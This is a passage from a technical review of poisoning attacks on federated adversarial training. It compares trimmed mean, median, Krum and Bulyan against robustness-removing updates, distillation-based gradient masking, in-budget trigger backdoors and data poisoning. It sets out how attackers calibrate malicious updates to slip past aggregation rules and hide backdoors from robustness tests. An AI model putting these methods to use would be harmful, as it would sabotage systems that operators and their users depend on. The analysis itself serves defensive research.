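The trim fraction $tm$ is $b/n$. With forty clients, $tm=0.05$ discards two values at each end, or 10% of all values. The median keeps only the middle value, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even.

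Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved guarantees for both trimmed mean and median. The trimmed-mean guarantee holds if the malicious share of clients is at most $tm$, which must be below one half. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) states the same condition as a count, requiring that attackers not outnumber the values trimmed at each end. The median has no trim parameter and tolerates a malicious share somewhat below one half. The exact limit depends on the number of clients, weights and training examples.

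Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and gives update $i$ a score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert U_i-U_j\rVert^2$$

Here $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. Colluders can send identical updates, which have a distance of zero from one another, but this doesn't help them much. If five of forty clients are malicious and $f=5$, the server scores each update against its 33 nearest neighbours, so at least 29 of a colluder's neighbours are honest. Krum requires $2f+2<n$, so it tolerates up to 18 attackers among 40 clients.

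Krum uses a single client's update, which works badly when clients have different data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the median and 86.6% for both trimmed mean and plain averaging.

Krum also adds up differences over all the weights, so a large change to one weight can be hidden by ordinary variation in the others. Bulyan adds a step to catch such changes. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. For each weight, it then averages only the $n-4f$ values closest to the median of that selection. Because Bulyan filters twice, it needs more honest clients. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021)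 gives the condition as $n\ge 4f+3$, which allows nine attackers among forty clients.

### What the guarantees promise

None of these rules removes the attackers' influence completely. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for one weight, and two attackers send very low values. The median of all nine values is 0.9 instead of 1.0. If the server trims two values from each end, it removes both malicious values but also 1.2 and 1.3, and the other five average 0.9.

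Sending −100 instead of 0.6 would give the attackers the same result. The spread of the honest values limits how far the attackers can move the weight in one round, but uneven data across clients increase this spread, and the attackers can push in the same direction round after round.

For $n$ clients with $k$ examples each, of whom a share $a$ are malicious, Yin and colleagues bound the final error in the model's weights under trimmed mean. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of weights, the bound is

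$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{k}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{kn}}$$

provided that $tm$ is at least $a$ and not many times larger. The term $1/\sqrt{kn}$ is the ordinary error from limited data. The attackers add $a/\sqrt{k}$, which is small when they are few, and Yin and colleagues show that no rule can do better in general.

In one test on handwritten digits, 5% of the machines trained on wrong labels. Plain averaging then reached 76.8% accuracy, while the median reached 87.2%, close to the 88.0% that averaging reached without an attack.

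The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that each sends a gradient computed at the current weights, not a model it has trained locally. Federated adversarial training of a neural network does not satisfy these assumptions. The bound above also applies only to strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. For a neural network's loss, Yin and colleagues prove only that training comes near a point where the gradient is small.

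The number of weights could also matter. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under a weaker assumption about how gradients vary, the error of both trimmed mean and the median can grow with the square root of the number of weights, even when attackers stay within the limit. MobileNetV2, the network in ARU's image experiments, has over two million weights, so this factor would be more than 1,000. That is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

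Krum's guarantee holds only if honest clients' gradients have small errors relative to the length of the true gradient. With forty clients and five attackers, the condition in the paper by Blanchard and colleagues requires a typical error below about a twelfth of that length. The true gradient shrinks as training converges, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training, when a one-shot ARU attack works best.

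An operator therefore can't assume a model is safe just because the attackers are few enough. If there are too many, even the idealised guarantee no longer holds.

### One attacker in one round

Kim and colleagues first repeated the one-shot attack by a single client, using trimmed mean at $tm=0.05$ and then the median. On all four datasets, this trim removes at least one value from each end, so there were never more attackers than values trimmed per end. The table compares the results with those of the hardened model under plain averaging and no attack.

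| Dataset | Robust, no attack | Robust, trimmed mean | Robust, median | Clean, no attack | Clean, trimmed mean | Clean, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.416 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.415 | 0.417 | 0.419 |
| CelebA | 0.516 | 0.465 | 0.481 | 0.809 | 0.796 | 0.786 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.380 | 0.369 | 0.386 | 0.728 | 0.697 | 0.670 |

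Without a defence, the same attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.004. Both robust averaging rules kept it within about one percentage point of the hardened model's 0.427.

The largest loss of robustness was about five points, on CelebA with trimmed mean. On FakeNewsNet, clean accuracy fell by almost six points with the median. These losses are no larger than the variation across clients, and the averaging rules may cause some of them, because they also discard values from honest clients. A run with the same rules and no attacker would separate the rules' effect from the attack's, but the paper's one-shot results do not include one.

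This attack is close to the easiest case for robust averaging. In the earlier example with a single weight, the attacker sends −31 while everyone else sends 1.0, so trimming one value at each end would remove the attacker's value.

### Five or ten attackers over twenty rounds

In each round of the gradual attack, the attackers cover only a fraction $\beta$ of the distance to their non-robust model $R$. Kim and colleagues hardened the CIFAR-10 model with plain averaging and switched to the robust rule only when the attack began. They report four settings for trimmed mean. The columns for values trimmed and attackers left over were calculated from their figures and the total of forty clients.

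| Attackers | $tm$ | Values trimmed at each end | Attackers left over | $\beta$ | Robust accuracy after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.121 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 in all four settings.

In every setting, there were more attackers than values trimmed from each end, so even if the attackers all sent the lowest values for a weight, at least one of those values would remain in the average.

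In the single-weight example, 35 honest clients send 1.0 and five attackers with $\beta=0.2$ send −0.28. Plain averaging gives 0.84. If the server trims two values at each end, three malicious values remain among 36 and the average is 0.893. If it trims four, one remains among 32 and the average is 0.96. If it trims eight, no malicious values remain and the average is 1.0.

Trimming two values therefore slows the attack by only a third. Trimming four slows it much more, but the weight still moves 5% of the remaining distance to $R$ in every round. If honest clients did nothing to reverse this, the weight would be about 64% of the way to $R$ after twenty rounds.

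The same calculation for the other settings roughly reproduces the pattern in the table. In the two settings that left robust accuracy at about 1%, the weight would move 20% or 22.5% of the remaining distance in each round. In the two that left robust accuracy at about 12%, the weight would move 5% or 6.7%. Real honest clients send different values and try to restore robustness, so this example can't be used to predict the accuracies. Still, it suggests that the number of attackers left after trimming, together with $\beta$, explains most of the differences.

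Kim and colleagues conclude that the gradual attack easily bypasses trimmed mean. Their CIFAR-10 figures support this only when the operator has set the trim too low. That is still a realistic danger, because an operator doesn't know how many clients are malicious. A higher trim also has a drawback, since at $tm=0.2$ the server ignores 40% of the values for every weight, and most or all of those can be honest. The most useful missing result is for five attackers and a trim of eight, which would test the same attack within the number of attackers that trimmed mean is designed to tolerate.

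The median did better than this. The attackers raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but they could defeat the median only when they controlled more than twenty of the forty clients. In the single-weight example, the median stays at 1.0 with up to 19 attackers, but with 21 it becomes whatever value they send. They would then no longer need to enlarge their updates, since they could all send $R$ and the server would adopt it completely.

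Smaller groups of attackers still reduced robustness slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because ARU updates are close to the average honest update. We should expect some loss with any median, since even a minority of attackers shifts the middle value when honest clients disagree.

They nevertheless focus on trimmed mean because they regard the median as worse for privacy. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, since both rules sort individual clients' values, whereas ordinary secure aggregation gives the server only the sum.

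### When the honest clients differ

The median can also reduce robustness without any attackers. Kim and colleagues compared two systems of honest clients that trained on about the same total number of adversarial examples. In one, 40% of each client's data was adversarial, while in the other, only 15 of the 40 clients could make adversarial examples. The uneven arrangement lowered the model's robustness by 14% with trimmed mean and by 20% with the median.

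A plausible explanation is that the median discards the 15 clients' updates as it would discard those of 15 attackers. If their training moves a weight to 1.1 while the other 25 clients send 1.0, the median is 1.0 and their contribution to that weight is lost. Trimmed mean keeps at least some of it unless the trim is very large. If many devices are too weak for adversarial training, a rule that protects the model from a minority of attackers may also prevent it from learning robustness from the devices that can do this training.

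In an easier test, Zizzo and colleagues divided MNIST evenly among 51 honest clients. Robust accuracy was 92.82% with trimmed mean and 92.71% with Bulyan, slightly above the 90.92% with plain averaging.

### Attacks within the limits

Some experiments keep the number of attackers within what the rule should tolerate. In one, from the 2025 version of the ARU paper, Kim and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 model with fifty clients. If the attack used the same fifty, a trim of $tm=0.2$ removed ten values at each end, equal to the number of attackers. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 allowed the ten attackers to "somewhat bypass" the rule and reduce robustness.

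This is weak evidence that staying within the limit may not be enough. The hardened CIFAR-100 model started with a robust accuracy of only 0.106, and the paper plots the decline without stating the values.

The attack looks more alarming in the 2023 version. Five of forty clients extracted a non-robust model and inserted it into a federation that used trimmed mean with a trim fraction of 0.15. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 0.209, compared with 0.662 for the hardened model without an attack, and clean accuracy was 0.752, compared with 0.781. When the median replaced trimmed mean, robust accuracy was 0.621. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 0.293 with trimmed mean and 0.427 with the median, compared with 0.428 without an attack.

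The five attackers were within the limit if the server discarded 15% of the values at each end, since it would then have removed six at each end. If it discarded 15% in total, it removed three at each end, two fewer than the number of attackers. The 2025 version counts per end and describes the rule in almost the same way, which favours six, but the 2023 version gives no example that would settle it.

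The size of the effect fits the smaller trim better. With $\beta=1$, each of the five attackers in the single-weight example sends −5.4. If two of these values are among the 34 left after trimming, they move the weight nearly halfway to $R$ in one round. If the server removes six values at each end, the weight doesn't move. Honest clients with uneven data send values that vary far more than in this example, so some malicious values could also have remained after the larger trim. The experiment can't prove that ARU defeats trimmed mean within its limit until somebody repeats it with a stated trim count.

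Zizzo and colleagues provide clearer evidence, though from a different attack. With 51 clients, they used the largest number of attackers that each rule should tolerate, which is 24 for trimmed mean and 12 for Bulyan. The attackers used a method from *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that is meant to stop a model from converging. The method does not specifically target robustness or require a replacement model.

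For each weight, suppose the honest values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Against trimmed mean, every attacker sends $\mu-1.5\sigma$. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, about one in fifteen of them is lower than this, so the attackers' value isn't extreme. Against Bulyan, the attackers are more cautious and send $\mu-\sigma$.

The rule that Zizzo and colleagues call trimmed mean also differs from the one in the ARU paper. *A Little Is Enough* distinguishes two versions of trimmed mean. One discards the extremes, and the other, which Bulyan uses in its second step, keeps the values closest to the median. Zizzo and colleagues kept the $n-2f$ values closest to the median. With 51 clients and $f=24$, the server averaged three values for each weight, so the rule was nearly a median.

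A minority group of 24 can control such a rule. If two or more of the 27 honest values are below $\mu-1.5\sigma$, then the median of the 51 values and the two others that the server averages with it are all malicious. With normally distributed honest values, this would happen for slightly more than half of the weights.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The two rules faced the same attack but at different strengths, so the table does not compare them on equal terms.

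| Dataset | Rule | Robust, no attack | Robust, attacked | Clean, no attack | Clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 92.82 | 46.20 | 99.03 | 93.98 |
| MNIST | Bulyan | 92.71 | 79.01 | 99.06 | 96.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 69.07 | 50.54 | 85.07 | 70.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 69.97 | 60.09 | 88.94 | 78.09 |

On MNIST with trimmed mean, robust accuracy fell by 47 points and clean accuracy by only five. The attackers had unhardened the model without intending to. These figures favour the defence, because Zizzo and colleagues report each model at its most robust, and the MNIST model's robustness dropped quickly after that peak.

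The same contrast did not appear on Fashion-MNIST. With trimmed mean, robust accuracy fell by 19 points and clean accuracy by 15. With Bulyan, clean accuracy fell slightly more than robust accuracy. An operator would notice a drop in clean accuracy of that size. MNIST digits are so easy to recognise that a considerably damaged model can still classify most unaltered ones correctly, so the MNIST result may reflect the dataset more than the model's robustness.

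Bulyan lost less on both datasets, and Zizzo and colleagues conclude that it was the only one of their three rules to offer meaningful protection. But it was tested against half as many attackers, and they sent values closer to the honest mean. Testing trimmed mean against 12 attackers would have made the comparison fairer.

These results also qualify the good performance of the median in the ARU tests. Kim and colleagues did not report an attack in which the attackers chose values to fit the spread of honest ones. The effect of such an attack depends strongly on the attackers' share. If honest values follow a normal distribution, five attackers among forty could move the median by about $0.2\sigma$ in a round, ten among forty by about $0.4\sigma$, and the 24 among 51 by about $1.6\sigma$. It is an open question whether five or ten attackers could repeat such small shifts over many rounds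 and remove robustness faster than honest adversarial training restores it.

In work by Zizzo and colleagues, a model that only appeared to be robust got past Krum. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, planted a trigger backdoor by making malicious updates resemble those that Krum tends to select, with no more attackers per round than Krum should tolerate. Kim and colleagues included Krum in their code but report no results for ARU against it.

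### Comparison with label flipping and random noise

Kim and colleagues also compared gradual ARU on CIFAR-10 with two cruder poisoning attacks, in which malicious clients either train on wrong labels or send random updates.

Both other attacks reduced robustness less than ARU did against trimmed mean. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ARU's stealth condition, which requires $R$ to classify clean images well. $R$ therefore resembles the hardened model, and updates towards it are closer to the honest ones. The other attacks have no such condition, so more of their values are extreme enough for the server to discard.

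This explanation is plausible, but the comparison may favour ARU because its attackers can adjust $\beta$ to suit the defence. Label flipping can also be adjusted. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that more wrongly labelled data makes an update larger and more harmful but also easier to filter out, so their version uses only as much as the server's rule will accept. They also developed a stronger attack that trains the global model to have a higher loss on ordinary data, then scales the update to get past the rule. Kim and colleagues compare ARU with neither of these attacks. They show their results only in a plot of robust accuracy, so it is also unclear how much the simpler attacks reduce clean accuracy.

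### How many clients an attacker needs

In the ARU experiments against trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, the attackers controlled five or ten of forty clients (12.5% or 25%). Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such shares unrealistic for systems that train on many people's devices. They estimate from surveys and discussions with experts that attackers could control at most about 0.1% of clients if they only tamper with training data, and at most about 0.01% if they send whatever weights they like, as ARU requires.

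The reason is that controlling many devices is difficult and expensive. An attacker has to break into each one, keep control of it and avoid detection. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable device costs roughly $25. At that price, a 12.5% share would cost over $3 billion, and a 0.01% share would cost $2.5 million. Somebody who already had secret access to millions of phones could probably make more money by stealing passwords than by attacking the model.

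These estimates assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. If one computer could pose as thousands of phones, the attacker would not need to buy or break into real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning.

The ARU experiments use only forty clients, all of which take part in every round, so they are more like a system run by a group of hospitals or banks. To control 12.5% of the clients, an attacker would have to compromise five organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this unlikely too, because such clients are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. Their argument is reasonable, but they offer no measurements to support it. A flaw in software shared by several hospitals could also give an attacker many clients at once. If only one hospital were compromised,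 the one-shot results suggest that either trimmed mean or the median would limit the damage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that plain averaging is already highly robust when the share of malicious clients is realistic. With 0.01% of clients sending malicious updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on a dataset of handwritten characters. With a robust rule and 1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. These figures are all for clean accuracy on models without adversarial training, so they don't show how much robustness the same number of attackers could remove from a hardened model.

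### The effect of sampling clients

When a server picks a few clients at random for each round, the share of malicious clients varies. A robust averaging rule can therefore fail in some rounds even if attackers are a clear minority overall.

Suppose 35% of all clients are malicious and the server draws five for each round. The chance that at least three of the five are malicious is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.35^{i}\,0.65^{5-i}\approx 0.24$$

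The attackers would hold a majority in about one round in four, and one such round is enough to replace the model if the server uses the median. If 1% of clients were malicious, they would hold a majority in only about one round in 100,000. Drawing more clients per round also makes a malicious majority less likely. With fifty clients per round and a malicious share of 35%, the chance would be about 1%.

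The same problem affects trimmed mean. If 12.5% of a large population is malicious and the server draws forty clients each round, it will draw five attackers on average. Trimming five values at each end would match that average, but more than five attackers would take part in 38% of rounds. Even trimming eight would be too few in about 5.5% of rounds.

If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and each round samples fifty clients, an attacker would take part in about one round in 200, and two would almost never appear together. A gradual attack would be very difficult, because honest clients would have hundreds of rounds to undo each small step. A one-shot attack would still be possible under plain averaging, since it needs only one client in one round, but trimming a single value at each end would usually remove that client's boosted values.

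## Other poisoned models that lose robustness or only appear to have it

An operator who tests an unhardened model with PGD will see that it has lost its robustness. Other poisoning attacks produce models that pass this test but are easily fooled by a better-chosen adversarial attack.

### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

Gradient masking leaves PGD without a useful gradient even when a small change to the image would fool the model. Defensive distillation, a training method originally meant to protect models from adversarial examples, can cause this masking.

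The method changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. With raw scores (logits) $z_i$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature is normally 1, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
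2. Replace the labels of the training images with the teacher's probabilities.
3. Train a second network, the student, on these new labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the student's temperature back to 1 and use it as the classifier.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the student learns to give a photograph of a car a 95% probability of being a car. At a temperature of 100, its two logits must differ by about 294. When the temperature returns to 1, the probability of the wrong class becomes about $10^{-128}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which is now exactly zero, so PGD leaves the photograph unchanged.

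Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the boundary between the classes stays in place. An attacker can therefore divide the masked model's logits by 100, run PGD with the restored gradient, and use the resulting image against the original classifier. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which needs no gradient from the masked model.

### The distillation attack on Krum

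In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues used defensive distillation to attack federated adversarial training. Their server used Krum, which adopts one client's update and discards the rest. An attacker whose update Krum selects does not need to boost it, because Krum does not average it with the others.

The attackers controlled 24 of the 51 clients. Each attacker distilled the global model on its own data at a temperature of 100. Retraining all the weights made their updates too unusual for Krum to select, so they retrained only the layer with the fewest weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

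| Test | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 97.41 | 88.42 | 85.49 | 77.33 |
| Ordinary PGD | 81.82 | 81.99 | 70.02 | 67.41 |
| Transfer attack | not reported | 12.64 | not reported | 33.74 |
| PGD with rescaled logits | not reported | 0.29 | not reported | 4.19 |

Under ordinary PGD, the poisoned MNIST model looked as robust as the honest one, but rescaling the logits reduced its robust accuracy to almost zero. Without the same test on the honest models, we can't tell exactly how much of the drop came from distillation. Most of it probably did, since honest adversarial training does not push the logits far apart in this way.

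The distillation attack lowered clean accuracy by eight or nine points. One-shot ARU with a ready-made model raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it was harder to notice on ordinary images. An operator who monitored only clean accuracy might therefore catch distillation but miss ARU, while one who monitored only PGD accuracy would catch ARU but miss distillation.

The distillation attack failed against trimmed mean and Bulyan. Zizzo and colleagues explain that the attack requires fine control over the weights, which the attacker loses when the server averages several values around the median. ARU is less sensitive to averaging because even a mixture of the robust and non-robust models serves the attacker's purpose.

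### A trigger within the perturbation budget

In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) made the attack work against the median by waiting until the model was close to convergence and at least three of the five clients the server drew for a round were malicious. They simulated 500 clients, of which 175 were malicious.

As replacements, they tried a distilled model and an adversarially trained model with a backdoor triggered by a pattern of faint vertical stripes. On MNIST, the stripes had a magnitude of 0.1, and the model had trained against changes of up to 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the stripes had a magnitude of 6/255, and the training limit was 8/255.

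Adversarial training is therefore supposed to make the stripes harmless. If adding them to a correctly classified photograph changes the model's prediction, that photograph has an adversarial example within the budget. A trigger that worked on 90% of test images would limit the model's true robust accuracy to about 10%, even if PGD attacks gave a higher figure.

PGD did not reveal this weakness:

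| Model | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly hardened | 98.78 | 92.03 | 72.71 | 40.24 |
| Distilled | 97.23 | 95.22 | 78.35 | 44.17 |
| With in-budget trigger | 98.81 | 94.10 | 74.70 | 32.47 |

The distilled models appeared more robust than the honest ones on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the distilled model was also more accurate on clean images, so an operator choosing between the models by these scores would prefer the poisoned one.

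The trigger was well hidden on MNIST but less so on CIFAR-10, where PGD accuracy fell by almost eight points. In the same paper, the server rejects any model with less than 90% of the previous round's accuracy. This rule would have rejected the CIFAR-10 model with the trigger if the previous model scored about as well as the honest one in the table. Zizzo and colleagues do not report how often the stripes worked, so the true robustness of these models is unknown. They show that certification, which computes a guarantee instead of searching for an attack, can expose both kinds of poisoned model.

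An attacker who chooses a network's weights can build one on which some gradient-based attack does much better than PGD. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would, but they based this on tests of unpoisoned networks.

Anyone with the weights can exploit a distilled model, just like an unhardened one, because the attack method is public. A trigger that stays within the perturbation budget mainly helps people who know its pattern.

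### Whether adversarial training helps or hinders trigger backdoors

An ordinary trigger, such as a yellow square, changes a few pixels by more than an $L_\infty$ budget usually allows, so adversarial training gives no guarantee against it. Such training can still make a backdoor harder or easier to plant, depending on the trigger and the perturbations used in training.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made the backdoor easier to plant. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from one class, and left the labels correct, which makes this kind of attack, called a clean-label attack, hard to spot. After training, they added the sticker to test images and measured how often the model assigned them to the poisoned class. The table gives percentages.

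| Dataset | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, adversarial training | PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2 | 67.2 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 | 18.4 |

The effect also appeared with much smaller triggers or less poisoned data. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the success rate from 31.1% to 69.8%. With the original sticker on only 1% of the images, the rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%.

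Weng and colleagues' explanation is that a hardened network relies more on robust features, such as bold patterns, and that a sticker appearing in only one class is bold and highly predictive. One of their results fits this explanation less well. A trigger that only removed the blue from a small patch also worked better after adversarial training (72.4% against 33.5% without it), although they consider it a non-robust feature.

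The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description. The reviewer suggested the narrower reading that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers that always occur with the correct class.

Later experiments support a narrower conclusion. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) varied both the trigger and the kind of change used in adversarial training. With a checkerboard sticker on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate rose as the $L_\infty$ training budget increased to 12/255, in agreement with Weng and colleagues. At 16/255, the success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

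Training against spatial changes, which move pixels instead of altering their values, cut the same sticker's success rate from 100% to 3.03%. It did so with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, which fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving the pixels distorts the sticker, so the network can no longer rely on it.

The results reversed for a trigger that blended a picture of Hello Kitty faintly into the whole image. Spatial training did not work well against it, but $L_\infty$ training with a budget of 4/255 reduced its success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%. This is consistent with adversarial training protecting against triggers that resemble the changes it trains on, because a blended picture changes many pixels modestly.

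Noisier training alone did not explain the protection. When Gao and colleagues replaced the adversarial changes with random ones that lowered clean accuracy about as much, the sticker still worked 45% of the time and the blended picture 57% of the time.

Operators don't know which trigger an attacker will choose, so Gao and colleagues combined $L_\infty$ and spatial training. The average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%. The later journal version also concludes that common forms of adversarial training are effective only against certain triggers.

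They call the earlier finding incomplete because it did not account for the size of the budget. Weng and colleagues had varied the attack strength and reported the same trend throughout, so the disagreement probably comes from the range of settings each group tried. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on watermarks and adversarial defences, still summarises the experiments as showing that robust models may be more vulnerable to backdoors. That fits the results for sticker triggers at common $L_\infty$ budgets but not those for the blended-picture trigger.

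Hardening may also make a planted trigger easier to remove. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger from the model and retrains the model to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse reduced a complex watermark's success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% in a hardened network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. However, they had poisoned the hardened network with correct labels and the ordinary one with wrong labels, so the difference may not be due to hardening alone.

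Conversely, there is less evidence on whether planting a trigger lowers general robustness. Weng and colleagues report that robustness varied little between triggers, but their results do not include a hardened network trained without poisoned data. In the 2021 federated experiment, which included this baseline, PGD accuracy rose by two points on MNIST and fell by eight on CIFAR-10. The drop is small compared with the loss from ARU, so a trigger backdoor is not a substitute for unhardening.

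Weng and Gao and their colleagues trained their models centrally and poisoned only the data. A federated attacker can send weights directly, so the protection that Gao and colleagues measured may not hold in federated learning. Honest clients can train against spatial changes but cannot make a malicious client do so.

### Poisoning the training data to reduce robustness

Attackers can also reduce a model's robustness by poisoning its training data, without sending any weights. Weng and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody as showing this. Later work designed such attacks for neural networks and for particular defences.

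#### Changing the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who can alter both the model and the test input. For a set of target inputs $\mathcal{T}$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0\in\mathcal{T}}\left[\min_{x\in\mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_0)}\ell(x,t;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is low when the model gives $x$ the attacker's chosen label $t$. The set $\mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_0)$ limits the change to each image, and $\mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)$ limits how much the poisoned model may differ from the original on other inputs. The attacker alternates between updating the image with PGD and updating the weights.

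Pang and colleagues report that combining adversarial examples, which alter only the input, with poisoning, which alters only the model, works much better than either attack alone. They call this effect mutual reinforcement. A small change to the model makes a small change to the image more effective, which the attacker can use to get past defences such as adversarial training.

This is close to ARU's objective. If the target set contained every image and any wrong label counted as success, the attacker would want a model that is accurate on clean inputs and wrong on slightly altered ones. But Pang and colleagues want to affect only chosen targets, whereas ARU is meant to make attacks easier on all inputs.

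#### Shrinking a certified radius

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked models that come with a robustness guarantee. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the second most common has $p_B$, the prediction cannot change within an $L_2$ distance of

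$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32. If they become 80% and 20%, the prediction is the same but the radius shrinks to 0.21.

Mehra and colleagues designed a poisoning attack to reduce a model's certified robustness. They slightly altered training images of one class and kept their correct labels. They chose the alterations by solving two nested problems. The inner one trains a model on the poisoned data with a robust method, and the outer one adjusts the data to minimise that model's average certified radius on the target class. The attack reduced this radius by more than 30%, and the poisoned data also worked against other training methods and network designs.

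Older poisoning attacks were ineffective against robust training methods, so an attacker had to target the training procedure directly. One older attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36%, but it reduced the accuracy of a network trained on noisy images only from 88.84% to 88.38%.

The certificates remain valid after this attack but cover smaller changes, so an operator could see the loss by comparing the radii with those of a clean model. In this respect, the attack resembles ARU more than distillation, because distillation makes an ordinary robustness test misleading.

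#### Misleading adversarial training

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a "stability attack" on adversarial training itself. The attacker makes small changes to the training images but leaves the labels correct, and when the victim carries out adversarial training as usual, the resulting model is not robust.

The paper explains the attack using a simple problem with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature with mean $y$ and $d$ weak features with mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. All features have standard deviation $\sigma$. An ordinary classifier uses every feature because many weak features are informative when combined.

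Suppose a test-time attacker can change each feature by $\epsilon=2\eta$. This moves the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so all the weak features point to the wrong label. If $d\ge 3/\eta^2$ and $\sigma\le(1-2\eta)/3$, the ordinary classifier is correct less than 1% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is correct more than 99% of the time. Adversarial training on clean data finds the second classifier because the weak features reduce accuracy under attack.

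The poisoner prevents this by moving every training feature towards the correct label by $\epsilon$. The weak features now have mean $(\eta+\epsilon)y$. During adversarial training, the simulated attack moves them back by $\epsilon$, which leaves

$$(\eta+\epsilon)-\epsilon=\eta$$

The weak features therefore still help during training, and adversarial training produces the ordinary, non-robust classifier. Real test examples lack the extra $\epsilon$, so an attacker can reverse their weak features.

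In this example, increasing the training budget to $\epsilon+\eta$ restores the robust classifier. A budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough for any dataset, because if the poisoner moved an image by at most $\epsilon$, every version of the original image changed by up to $\epsilon$ at test time is within $2\epsilon$ of the poisoned one. Tao and colleagues recommend about $1.5\epsilon$ to $1.75\epsilon$ in practice.

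ARU's extraction method uses wrongly labelled images, which may also work by strengthening non-robust features. The stability attack instead keeps the true label and works through the victim's own training.

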